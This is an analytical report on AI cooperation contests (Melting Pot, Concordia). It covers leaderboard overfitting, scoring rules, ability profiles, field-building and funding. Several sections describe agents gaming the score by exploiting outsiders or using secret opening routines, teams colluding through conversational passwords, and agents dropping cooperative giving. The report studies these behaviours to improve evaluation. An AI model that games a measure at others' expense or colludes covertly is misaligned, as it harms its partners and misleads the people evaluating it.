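Most research on overfitting to leaderboards concerns prediction contests, where entrants might label photographs or forecast sales. Organisers usually split the test data into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking.

Public scores become unreliable when entrants use them to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed giving entrants less to work with. Their leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so entrants can't learn from tiny changes that are mostly chance. They proved that after k submissions on n test items, the leaderboard's error is at most a constant multiple of

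(log k ÷ n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with the square root of k, which is much faster.

A small test set weakens this protection. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked the Ladder using 120 simulated cases, roughly a third of which were used for the public leaderboard. None of their 1,000 predictor variables was related to the outcome. They added one variable at a time, using jumps in the public score to choose it. After ten rounds, their error on the public leaderboard was about 0.4, where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. Their expected error on the final data was still about 1. The attack requires unlimited submissions, and their remedy was to add some randomness to the published scores.

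Contest entrants sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson contest with close to 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had been adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

But this seems unusual. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests on Kaggle, the largest platform for prediction contests, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

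Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, make a stronger claim for contests, arguing that a published test soon ends up in the training data of new models, whereas a contest can put many teams to work on a new task at once. They did this work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they are frank about what goes wrong. In one contest, entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals in recordings from a radio telescope. The organisers had generated the signals at a slightly lower numerical precision than the background, which was enough to tell them apart. The secret opening moves in Melting Pot similarly identified outsiders by a feature of the test that had nothing to do with whether they were good partners.

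### Why agents are harder to test than predictions

The Kaggle findings give some reassurance about contests between agents, but less than a study of 120 contests might suggest. One of the few exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found to the general pattern had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The Melting Pot final raises a similar concern. Each submission played 4,080 episodes, but these were 80 repeats of each of only 51 scenarios in four games. Playing a scenario 80 times gives a fairly precise measure of an agent's performance in that scenario, but little information about how it would do in a new one.

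*MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for search engines, points out that a ranking can be overfitted even if it stays stable when researchers resample the test data. The leaderboard's top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth, depending on the measure, on a private set of 45 queries.

The Ladder wouldn't help much either. A Melting Pot team could make about 20 submissions in the ten-day practice round. For that many submissions, Blum and Hardt's expression for the Ladder's error is about 0.08 with 5,000 test items but 0.63 with 12, the number of practice scenarios. The expression leaves out a constant and assumes scores between 0 and 1, so these figures are only a rough guide, but an error near 0.63 would make the guarantee nearly useless.

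The statistical requirements also conflict with the purpose of the contests. Blum and Hardt assume that all test items come from the same source, and Roelofs and colleagues do not study changes in the type of data. The similarity between Melting Pot's public and held-out scenarios would suit their analyses, but it weakens claims about cooperating with strangers. Sculley and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they argue that tests of generative AI should use tasks unlike anything the model has seen.

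The most important difference from labeling photographs is that an agent's partners react to what it does and can end up worse off. If an agent earns its points by pushing outsiders aside, it will probably do the same in the private scenarios, and its public and private scores will closely match. That match shows that the result is repeatable, but not that the agent was cooperative, so even perfect protection against overfitting would not have solved the main problem of the Melting Pot contest.

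### Counting what happens to everyone else

The most direct fix is to include the background agents' returns in the score. Trivedi and colleagues recommend studying these returns as a secondary measure, partly because they may indicate how trained agents would affect people. Publishing the returns without using them in the ranking would expose harmful agents, but contestants would still have a reason to build such agents.

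Suppose the score is the focal agents' average return plus w times the background agents' average return. In the earlier invented dispute over land, peace gave all three players 10 points, while aggression gave the two focal agents 14 each and the background agent 1. Peace scores 10 + 10w and aggression scores 14 + w, so peace scores higher only if w is greater than 4/9, or about 0.44.

But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any weight large enough to protect the outsider in the land dispute also rewards agents for letting defectors exploit them. An agent that cooperates with an unconditional defector gets 0 and gives the defector 5, for a score of 5w. If it defects, both get 1, for a score of 1 + w. Cooperating therefore scores higher whenever w is greater than 0.25.

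Organisers could use different weights in different scenarios, since they know which of their bots are defectors. They would then be deciding in advance whose losses count, which is defensible but relies heavily on their judgement. Another option is to set a floor and give an entry no credit for a scenario if it leaves the background agents much worse off than a passive agent would. This would stop the worst attacks but let an agent take everything above the floor, and organisers would still need an exception for punishing free riders.

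Changing the measure of social welfare has similar trade-offs. Suppose aggression is more profitable and yields the three players 16, 16 and 1. The simple sum is now higher under aggression than under peace, by 33 to 30. Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' returns, is higher under peace, by 1,000 to 256, and so is Rawlsian welfare, by 10 to 1. Either of the last two measures would protect the outsider better here.

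Both measures can fail in the contest's own games. In Allelopathic Harvest, players can lose points and might finish below zero. Returns of −2, −3 and 10 multiply to 60, which beats the 40 from returns of 2, 2 and 10, so an agent could raise the product by pushing a second player below zero. Organisers could prevent this by measuring returns from a lower starting point, but the choice of that point would affect the ranking. Rawlsian welfare would give every entry the same score when playing with the Territory: Rooms bot that does nothing, because that bot presumably earns nothing whatever the others do.

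Trivedi and colleagues propose using several measures at once. This makes such tricks harder because an agent has to do well on every measure, but contestants will optimise for whatever rule combines them.

### Combining the four games

Ranking entries on each substrate separately could stop specialists from winning, depending on how the organisers combine the results. Suppose a specialist scores 2.2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four substrates, and a steady entry scores 1.0 on all of them.

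| Rule | Specialist | Steady entry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.1 | 1.0 | Specialist |
| Average, with each score capped at 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Steady entry |
| Number of substrates won | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 1.0 | Steady entry |

Counting wins stops one very high score from making up for several failures, but it doesn't necessarily reward all-round ability. If a second specialist scores 0.2, 0.2, 2.2 and 1.8 on the four substrates, the two specialists win two each and the steady entry wins none. Separate prizes for each substrate would make this worse, since a team could sensibly ignore three of the four.

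Using the lowest score rewards all-round ability, which fits the idea that a cooperative agent should cope with many kinds of situation. However, it gives teams no reason to improve on any substrate except their weakest. An entry scoring 0.5 everywhere would beat one scoring 2.0 on three substrates and 0.4 on the fourth. It also lets one accident decide a team's whole result, as team rookie's mix-up of red and blue berries would have done.

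The capped average is probably the best compromise of the four, until so many teams reach the cap that the score can't distinguish them. But none of these rules accounts for how an agent got its points, so the steady entry might have scored 1.0 everywhere by taking advantage of its partners.

### New scenarios and new partners

More varied hidden scenarios would make it harder to prepare for particular bots. Sculley and colleagues describe the Konwinski Prize, a contest for programming agents whose organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems that appeared during that time. The organisers of a cooperation contest could similarly build bots after the deadline, ideally with designers who hadn't worked on the public ones. They would need new bots for each contest, since Trivedi and colleagues planned to release their held-out scenarios and Smith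 and colleagues have released theirs.

This repair would deal with the two-defections calculation, but the secret opening moves would still work against any stranger that doesn't know the routine, however original its behaviour. Variety also makes the organisers' job harder, because they need to check that every scenario rewards cooperation. A mistake would reward selfish agents. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the full Melting Pot suite is already so diverse that no reasonable-sounding measure works well across all of it.

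Cross-play changed the order of Concordia's finalists considerably. Under it, teams gain much less from fitting an agent to the organisers' habits, but each agent's partners are also its rivals. Suppose two finalists can make a deal worth 10 points to each. If one spoils the deal so that it earns 6 and the other earns 3, it gives up 4 points but finishes ahead of its rival. Elo rewards this if a win means earning more than the other agent. Ranking agents by their average return across many partners would remove much of the incentive to spoil deals, though in a small final a team could still move up by keeping its closest competitor's average down.

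Collusion between teams is another risk. Concordia's rules disqualified multiple entries by one person and collaborative entries that overlapped significantly. Two teams could still agree on a password for their agents to use in conversation, which requires hardly any shared code. Cross-play results also depend on which other agents are entered, because an agent that does well among hard bargainers may do badly among generous ones.

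### Restricting hand-written rules

A ban on hand-written agents would have excluded the Melting Pot winner and made its approach harder to copy, but it would have been difficult to enforce. A team could write the rules by hand, record the resulting agent playing thousands of games, and submit a neural network trained to imitate it. The network would count as a trained agent but follow the same policy. Imitation is also a legitimate technique, and Trivedi and colleagues mention imitation combined with reinforcement learning among the approaches that beat the baselines. A ban would make no sense in Concordia, because the scaffolds that contestants submit are themselves hand-written code.

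It would also shut out entrants who can't afford to train agents. A narrower restriction seems better, such as filling the focal seats with agents from different teams so that agents wouldn't reliably meet copies of themselves. This would make secret routines much less useful, whether a person wrote them or an agent learned them. But the test would no longer show what happens when one design makes up most of a population, which was the purpose of resident mode.

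### Exploits as findings

One reply is that exploits are useful because they show organisers what their measure fails to capture. In leaderboard research, for example, the attack by Chaibub Neto and colleagues revealed a weakness in the Ladder and led directly to an improved version. Sculley and colleagues also argue that thousands of teams working on the same problem find flaws in it quickly.

This is a good argument, since people who design a measure tend to miss its flaws. The Melting Pot contest supports it, because contestants found loopholes that the organisers hadn't anticipated.

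However, an exploit looks like progress if nobody investigates it, and the ranking alone would have shown only that Marlshmallows had an excellent agent. The organisers discovered the problem by watching recordings and comparing the returns of focal and background agents. The argument also works better for unexpected exploits than for known ones, and a year before the contest, Agapiou and colleagues had recommended checking for harm to outsiders.

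The value of an exploit also depends on what the organisers do about it. Concordia added cross-play and a protocol that counts how many players cooperate, but it still gave prizes for agents' own returns, so it applied only part of the lesson. Organisers who want to know where a measure fails could offer a separate prize for the most damaging exploit. Contestants would then have a reason to explain their exploits during the contest, when the organisers could still fix the score, and the main prize could go to an agent that cooperates.

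## Research, software and careers after the contests

Each contest left a report, test scenarios, the code for running them and at least some of the submitted agents.

| | Melting Pot | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| Report | NeurIPS 2024, Datasets and Benchmarks track | Written for NeurIPS 2025 |
| Scenarios | 22 public ones, plus 51 held-out ones that the organisers promised to release | Five substrates with all their contest scenarios |
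| Software | A frozen copy of Melting Pot, training code and a submission kit | Concordia version 1.8.9, with evaluation scripts |
| Agents | The winner's code is online | A zip file of contestants' agents |
| Analysis | Scenario tags and eight ability profiles | Scenario tags and ability profiles for some agents |

The Concordia report thanks its anonymous reviewers and includes the NeurIPS checklist, but doesn't state whether the conference accepted it.

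The Melting Pot agents are harder to reuse than this list suggests. Trivedi and colleagues describe a training method as a function F that takes a substrate M and produces a population of agents, f = F(M). Contestants submitted the populations, one for each game. Anyone who wants to try a team's method on another game in the suite needs F, which means the training code as well as the finished agents. The winning entry has no F to recover, and a rule about lining up along the west wall in Clean Up is no use in another game.

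Concordia's agents should transfer better to new settings, because each had to play any character in any of the five substrates. Smith and colleagues write that adding the released agents to version 1.8.9 will reproduce the results, provided the language model is the same. Using a newer model is a new experiment, so a researcher would want to run the rational_agent baseline with that model too. If taehun_cgcal beats the baseline with Gemma but not with a stronger model, its scaffold was probably making up for a weakness in Gemma that the stronger model doesn't have.

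### Ideas from the entries

Some of the Melting Pot teams' technical notes could help other researchers. The rewards an agent can earn differ a lot between the four games, so it is hard to find training settings that suit them all. MeltingTeam and Tess-v1 both used PopArt, a technique that rescales an agent's reward estimates during training. MeltingTeam found that it made learning faster and more stable, especially in Territory: Rooms, where rewards can grow by orders of magnitude. But at the learning rate Agapiou and colleagues had published, PopArt rescaled the estimates too quickly, so the team's early agents never left their own rooms.

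MeltingTeam also reported what didn't work. Letting the critic see the whole game during training slowed the process without a clear benefit, and the team gave up on contrastive predictive coding after trouble implementing it. Researchers seldom publish such failures, so the report may save other teams a few weeks. But these are one team's impressions, without controlled comparisons to support them.

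The Concordia organisers had wanted the agents for a report on which designs lead to more cooperation. Smith and colleagues sort the designs into four types but don't compare how the types performed. The examples they give finished in very different places by Elo in the evaluation round, among 26 agents including the baseline:

| Type | Recognisable examples | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|
| Socially intelligent and strategic | BIGAINLCo_synthetic_tom, GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal | 10, 14 |
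| Cooperative and collaborative | taehun_cgcal | 4 |
| Architecture-focused | CUCPLUS_suCCess | 22 |
| Risk- and value-driven | hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 |

One or two agents per type can't show which type is best. The types also overlap, since an agent can infer other people's goals and avoid risk at the same time.

With the released code, a later researcher could properly test an idea from a contest agent by removing it and running the same scenarios again. The report describes 19 designs in their makers' words, and about 15 of these match a ranked agent by name. Some of their ideas make sense well outside the contest. GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal, for instance, combined negotiation techniques with the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, and kept track of other characters' reputations. The entry from Bancolombia and the Universidad de los Andes,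 which came ninth, tried to predict the consequences of each action before choosing.

### How an ability profile works

A single average hides what an agent is good at. An ability profile splits it into several numbers and uses them to predict how the agent would score in a scenario it hasn't played. Trivedi and colleagues built profiles for eight Melting Pot entries as follows:

1. They labelled each scenario with its demands. They wrote 16 tags, but the model uses only four of them (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility), along with the four games.
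2. They gave each entry eight unknown abilities, one for each demand.
3. The model subtracts each demand d from the matching ability a and puts the difference through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An ability that equals the demand gives 0.5.
4. It multiplies the results together, along with a noise term, to get the predicted score: σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × … × noise.
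5. The researchers then ran this backwards. They knew the demands and the actual scores (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and used Bayesian inference to estimate which abilities would best explain them.
6. To predict the score in a new scenario, they label its demands and run the model forwards.

The estimates of Clean Up ability ranged from 1.28 to 2.22. In a hypothetical scenario that requires only Clean Up and visiting, both with demands set at 1, two entries might each have a visiting ability of 1. Leaving out noise, the model predicts about 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.39 for the entry with the highest Clean Up ability and 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.28 for the one with the lowest. Because the model multiplies these factors, even perfect Clean Up play couldn't raise the prediction above 0.5. The model thus assumes that a strength never fully makes up for a weakness, which seems reasonable for cooperation.

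To test the profiles, Trivedi and colleagues fitted them to 90% of the results, predicted the remaining 10%, and did this three times. They compared the profiles with two other methods. The simpler one predicts that a team will get its average score in every scenario. The other, XGBoost, usually predicts well but doesn't produce a profile that a person can read.

| Method | Mean squared error, as stated | Typical error on the 0–1 scale | Mean squared error, recalculated from the eight teams |
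|---|---|---|---|
| Team's average | 0.042 | 0.20 | 0.055 |
| Ability profile | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| XGBoost | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.013 |

The typical error is the square root of the stated figure, or about 16 points out of 100 for a profile and 20 for the team's average.

The last column differs from the stated averages, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* has the same mismatch in its published version. The most likely explanation for the largest gap is a misprint. One team's error is printed as 0.120, and if it should be 0.012, the first average would be 0.042, as stated. In that case, the profiles beat the team's average for six of the eight teams and tied with it for the other two, including the team with the misprint. They would still be an improvement overall.

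The team's average is also easy to beat. The leading teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, so knowing which game a scenario belonged to could be enough to improve on it. A tougher comparison would use each team's average within each game, which Trivedi and colleagues don't report. There is some evidence that the profiles capture more than the choice of game, because XGBoost relied heavily on whether the focal agents were visitors, as well as on whether the game was Clean Up or Territory: Rooms.

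The comparison with XGBoost is also a bit unfair to the profiles. XGBoost drew on all 408 results from the eight entries, so it could learn from one team's results which kinds of scenario were hard for everybody. Each profile had only its own team's 51 results, about 46 of them for fitting. Some of the gap between 0.012 and 0.025 may therefore come from the profiles having less data, not from the requirement that they be readable.

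Trivedi and colleagues hope to predict results in new environments that someone has already labelled, but they tested their predictions only on scenarios from the same four games. Half of the abilities are also named after those games. "Clean Up ability" mostly restates that a team did well in Clean Up, so it doesn't help predict results in a fifth game. Only the other four abilities could carry over to new environments.

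For Concordia, Smith and colleagues used the same method with some changes. They kept only the tags associated with lower scores, so that every remaining tag marked a difficulty, and showed profiles only for agents whose R² was at least 0.35. R² is the share of the variation in an agent's scores that the model accounts for. An R² of 0.35 means the model's typical error is about 19% smaller than if it always guessed the agent's average score. The reported Melting Pot figures correspond to an R² of about 0.40 for the profiles and 0.71 for XGBoost.

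Ordinary linear regression predicted the Concordia scores about as well, and its results are also easy to read, so the case for the more elaborate method is weaker there. For now the profiles are probably most useful for debugging, because a team that sees a low visiting ability knows which recordings to watch first.

### Use by other researchers

A later paper reuses the contests' work if it runs the 51 held-out scenarios, the Concordia contest scenarios or one of the submitted agents, or if it builds on the tags and profiles. Both contests ran on software that already existed, so a paper from 2025 or 2026 that only trains agents in Melting Pot or simulates a village in Concordia isn't evidence that the contests had an effect. A paper that only cites a contest report in its introduction isn't evidence either.

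The Concordia contest reused Melting Pot's division into resident and visitor scenarios, its practice of tagging scenarios, and its ability profiles. This shows that the first contest shaped the second, but largely the same people ran both, so it is a much weaker sign of influence than reuse by a group with no connection to either.

Use by such groups, including runs of the scenarios or agents with newer models, has not been checked for this report, so the lack of examples here does not mean there are none.

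### The leading contestants

The table lists the known members of leading teams. Trivedi and colleagues describe five of the top six Melting Pot entries. They credit nine contestants as authors without saying which teams they were on, but Benjamin Swain's name appears in the link to the Marlshmallows code, and Qin and colleagues describe team rookie's method as their own. For Concordia, the Cooperative AI Foundation named the members of all five finalist teams.

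| Team | Known members | Affiliation | Work on cooperation beyond the contest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows (2023, 1st) | Benjamin Swain | Unknown | None in one index of papers |
| rookie (2023, 2nd) | Haoyuan Qin, Mian Deng, Ziwei Deng | Xiamen University | A paper about their entry |
| monkey_king, Tess-v1, MeltingTeam (2023, top six) | Not matched to names | Unknown | Unchecked |
| taehun_cgcal (2024, 1st) | Taehun Cha | Korea University | Unchecked |
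| fluffyagent_v16 (2024, 2nd) | Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel | Independent | Unchecked |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent (2024, 3rd) | Hyeonggeun Yun | Companoid Labs, Herbert Computer | Unchecked |
| super_agent (2024, finalist) | Sneheel Sarangi, Chetan Talele | Independent | Unchecked |
| MegaMind (2024, finalist) | Aliaksei Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev, Ilya Makarov | Coframe and several universities and institutes | Unchecked |

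Benjamin Swain's author page in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists one publication, the contest report. Swain may have been new to academic machine learning and drawn in by the contest, at least for one paper, or may have entered for fun and gone back to other work. The index wouldn't show software, a job at an AI company or a paper in a venue it doesn't cover.

Qin and colleagues wrote their own paper describing their entry, with details that would help someone rebuild it. They sampled 1,000 moments of play at random, had people label what each part of the image showed, and trained a network to recognise the objects. The paper also lists the mix of players used in training. For example, the team used four focal agents and one simple computer-controlled player in Clean Up, where it reports coming first.

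But the paper reports only the contest results, so it doesn't show how much the labelled images, the value decomposition or the preset strategies each contributed. The authors say they plan to make the agents better at judging which way other players are facing and at predicting opponents' moves. Both would help in Melting Pot, but it's unclear how much either has to do with cooperation in general. The paper is encouraging but weak evidence that a contest leads to research.

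The organisers carried on from the Melting Pot contest to the Concordia contest, but there is no sign that the leading contestants did. None of the nine contestants who co-authored the Melting Pot report is among the roughly 70 contestants named in the Concordia report a year later. Nine people is a tiny sample, though, and some of them may have entered Concordia without being named. A team that trained neural networks on images also had no particular reason to be interested in writing scaffolds for a language model.

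Filling in the last column of the table wouldn't show what the contests caused, since the leading contestants may already have been interested in cooperation. Melting Pot contestants have also had more time to produce later work. By October 2026, nearly three years had passed since the Melting Pot final but less than two since Concordia's, and a research project can easily take that long to appear in print.

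Comparing teams just above and below a cut-off would be more informative. Concordia's fifth and sixth teams had almost equal Elo ratings, but only the fifth reached the final, so a difference in what their members did next could be due to the final and the attention it brought. One pair is far too few, so organisers would have to collect career data over many contests. This would measure only the effect of reaching a final. Measuring the effect of entering at all, which matters more for building a field, would require a comparison with people who never entered.

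### Contests after 2024

The Concordia contest followed the Melting Pot contest within a year, and Trivedi and colleagues had described it in advance as a successor. In its March 2025 wrap-up, the foundation announced no third contest but looked forward to the development of the Concordia software. Smith and colleagues call for more environments and for models that coordinate better with strangers. Their checklist mentions a "2025 NeurIPS Concordia Contest", but this looks like a mistake, because their paper is about the 2024 contest. No check was made for later announcements of another contest by the foundation or its partners.

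The MindGames challenge at NeurIPS 2025 may be a successor from outside the foundation, but its rules and results also remain unchecked. To qualify, it would need to include games in which players can gain together, and to pair agents with partners they hadn't encountered in development. A contest that rewarded only outwitting other players would keep language-model researchers working on multi-agent problems, but would return them to the competitive games that the field already favoured.

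## Whether contests make multi-agent safety less neglected

Multi-agent safety is research on the dangers that arise when AI agents interact, such as conflict, exploitation and collusion. It overlaps heavily with cooperative AI, but it also covers agents that cooperate with one another and harm everyone else. A contest makes this subject less neglected if it adds researcher time or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

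As a made-up example, suppose a contestant spends half her working time on multi-agent safety for four years after a contest, which adds up to two years of work. If she would have spent a quarter of her time on it anyway, the contest added only one year. If she would otherwise have spent that year on another AI safety problem, the contest took work away from a problem that may be just as neglected.

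The organisers' own time counts against the total. Concordia had 14 organisers, many of whom already did multi-agent research. If each spent two months on the contest (again an invented figure), it took 28 months of work away from the field. Some of that time produced scenarios and software that other people can use. A contest that produced nothing reusable would have to attract 28 months of new work to make up for the organisers' time.

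Contest funding, too, adds to the field only if it would otherwise have been spent outside it. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to support cooperative AI, so it would probably have spent its contest money on other work in the field. Google DeepMind's contribution is more likely to have added to the field's resources. The foundation credits the company's co-sponsorship for the $33,000 of computing that Concordia contestants received.

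### The size of the field

Estimates of how many people work on multi-agent safety are rough. A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy and other non-technical work. It labels only two technical groups as multi-agent, Vincent Conitzer's group (8 people) and the organisation Softmax (3 people). Together they have under 2% of the 645 technical staff listed.

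Eleven people is a minimum, and probably a very low one. The count gives each organisation a single label, so it places the Google DeepMind researchers who helped build both contests in a general category. It also leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation. Readers objected that it misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, which is a serious gap for a subject whose grants go mostly to universities.

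The foundation's programmes give another rough indication of the field's size. Tilli (2025) writes in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that 150 people applied for the foundation's first doctoral fellowships and 16 received one. A copy of the foundation's home page on Longterm Wiki gives 14 fellows for the 2026 cohort. Its summer schools had over 65 participants in 2025 and 45 in 2026. Some people will be counted in several of these figures, and others were only trying the subject out. The figures would fit either several dozen committed researchers or a few hundred.

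The funding figures are a little better. According to Tilli, the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £657,000 (about $840,000) in new grants in 2024. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes a much larger sum, announced in June 2026 with the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years, so the fund could pay for 10 large projects or 33 or more smaller ones. Applications closed on 8 August and decisions were due in the autumn, so the fund can't have added many researchers yet.

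Ten million dollars is about twelve times what the foundation awarded in 2024, but some of it may not be new funding for the subject. Google DeepMind and ARIA were already interested in multi-agent safety and might have spent some of the money on it anyway. But the total also omits what AI companies spend internally and what other funders offer. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, for instance, invites work on preventing collusion between AI agents.

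There is little sign that the contests brought this money in. According to the announcement, three papers inspired the fund: one by Google DeepMind on the safety of networks of agents, one by ARIA on trust between agents, and the foundation's own 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The contests may have helped indirectly, because Lewis Hammond, first author of the foundation's report, co-organised both. But he was already the foundation's research director and could have written the report without running a contest.

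### What each final team cost

The disclosed support comes to a few thousand dollars per final team.

| Contest and type of support | Total | Final teams | Per final team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot, the most that the organisers advertised | $70,000 | 23 | About $3,000 |
| Melting Pot, the foundation's grant | $134,175 | 23 | About $5,800 |
| Concordia, prizes and computing provided | $43,000 | 25 | About $1,700 |

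The first row is the total of the prizes, computing credits and travel grants on offer. The second comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, which records a grant of $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT for the contest. The list doesn't break this figure down, so it may include some or all of the money in the first row, and adding the two could count that money twice. The entry also mentions 672 submissions from 117 teams. Since Trivedi and colleagues counted only 73 teams that submitted during development, 117 is probably the number that registered.

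Concordia's $43,000 is about a third of Melting Pot's grant, mainly because the figure leaves more out. It excludes any travel grants the foundation paid and the salary of Chandler Smith, one of Concordia's main organisers, who was a research engineer at the foundation.

Evaluation costs are also missing. In the Melting Pot final, 23 teams could each enter three submissions, and each submission ran for 4,080 episodes, so the final could have required more than 280,000 episodes. Trivedi and colleagues thank AIcrowd for providing the computing power but don't say what it cost.

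Cost per final team also has little to do with neglect, because a team that never works on cooperation again costs as much as one whose members build careers on it. A funder needs to know the cost per researcher who stays in the field because of the contest. If Melting Pot produced one such researcher, the grant alone comes to $134,175, and if it produced five, about $27,000 each. Too little is known about what the entrants did next to choose between those figures.

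The cost of a doctoral student is a useful comparison for Melting Pot's grant. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has modelled the value of its own recruitment programmes, assumes that a student costs $250,000 over five years. At that rate, the grant would have paid for a student for two years and eight months. The contest was a better use of the money if it added more comparable research than the student would have produced in that time. That isn't much research for an event with over 600 registrations, but it isn't obvious that the contest added more.

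### What earlier contests left behind

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held the two best-known contests about cooperation, in which computer strategies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that Axelrod gave no prize money but devoted a good deal of his book to the top strategies.

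Tit for tat can be stated in one sentence, so people who never saw the code could argue about it and test it in other settings. The two NeurIPS contests haven't yet produced a similar result, since Melting Pot's winning rules don't carry over to other games and explanations of taehun_cgcal's win are still guesses. Axelrod's example suggests that a contest can build a field through a memorable result even if none of its entrants stay in the field. But his is the most famous case, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary contest achieves. Oesterheld mentions two less famous Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, one of them his own.

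A regular contest may work differently from a one-off. Trivedi and colleagues cite the 13th Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, from 2022, as an earlier contest about negotiation. A recurring event lets supervisors plan student projects around it, and someone who does badly can return with a better agent. Melting Pot and Concordia were so different that two months' work on the first gave a team little head start in the second. After thirteen rounds, early entrants to the negotiation contest have also had time to build careers in the field. Its organisers could trace them, which would probably reveal more about field-building than another survey of recent contestants.

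The contest's long run is also a reason for caution, because contests can evidently continue for years without drawing mainstream machine learning researchers to their subject. In 2020, the people who launched cooperative AI still thought that machine learning focused too much on games of pure conflict.

A contest can attract many entrants even if they have no interest in safety. Suárez and colleagues report that earlier Neural MMO contests, which focused on general reinforcement learning, drew over 1,200 participants and 3,500 submissions in total. In Neural MMO, agents compete for resources in a large simulated world. Many people evidently enjoy building agents for complicated multi-agent games, and some of Melting Pot's 600 participants presumably entered for the same reason.

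The 2023 Neural MMO contest also shows that entrants can learn to remove cooperative behavior when the score doesn't reward it. The two winning teams disabled their agents' ability to give items or gold to other players because giving didn't benefit them. The third-placed team rewarded its agents for giving and completed about half as many tasks in the final, although the three entries differed in many other ways.

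Even a contest about cooperation can have this problem if teams gain by harming the rivals they play. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each strategy would play only against the other group but be ranked only within its own, so no team would gain when an opponent did badly. The rankings would be less precise because each strategy would meet fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would meet 20 instead of 39. Concordia could have done this with its 25 final teams, but its five finalists would have met only two or three opponents each.

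### An attempt to price a safety contest

In its models, the Center for AI Safety compares a contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, with a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, and with paying someone to do research. Entrants in the contest looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours in a neural network that only a particular input triggers.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. For each participant, the modellers multiply

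type of researcher × ability × time spent on research × relevance of the topic × productivity × chance of still working in AI × discount for later work

and add up the results over a career. They then subtract the same sum for a world without the programme, which is the test for reduced neglect in numerical form. A professor counts as ten research scientists, while an engineer or a current doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. Research done a year later is worth 20% less, on the view that early work does more to shape a young field.

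| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical contest on making AI less inclined to seek power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Talented scientist paid for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Talented doctoral student paid for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

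The modellers estimate that the $65,000 contest produced 26 research years, but they count trojan research as ten times as relevant as their reference topic, so this is equivalent to 2.6 years of an average scientist's work on trojans. On these estimates, the contest was still more cost-effective than paying a scientist or a student directly. It was less cost-effective than the workshop and the social event, partly because it attracted many engineers and few professors.

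The result depends on how much entrants' later research changes. In the model, half of the researchers who entered were already working on trojans, and only 2% of entrants' research moved towards trojans afterwards. If Concordia had the same effect on all 197 participants, and all were full-time researchers, it would have added the equivalent of about four researchers. At 0.2%, it would have added the equivalent of less than half a researcher. Either percentage could be right, and a survey of ordinary size could not distinguish them.

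The modellers based such figures on what practitioners told them they believed, a method they admit is unreliable. Some of the results are hard to believe, such as the estimate that the social event added about half an adjusted research year per attendee. The table is therefore weak evidence that social events work better than contests.

The model is more useful for comparing the two contests. The modellers estimate that the hypothetical contest on power-seeking is 25 times better per dollar than the real one on trojans, mostly because they consider its topic ten times as relevant. That relevance rating is an opinion, but whatever the exact number, a contest on the wrong skill can attract many people and achieve very little.

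### Grants, fellowships and summer schools

The foundation lists 12 grants up to December 2024, worth roughly $3.1 million, of which Melting Pot received about 4%. The effects of some of the other grants are much easier to trace. One of the largest, $500,000, went to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which accounted for 8 of the 11 multi-agent staff in the 2025 count. The laboratory may have had other funding, and Conitzer, an established researcher, would surely have done related work anyway. Still, the grant funded a laboratory that exists and works on the subject.

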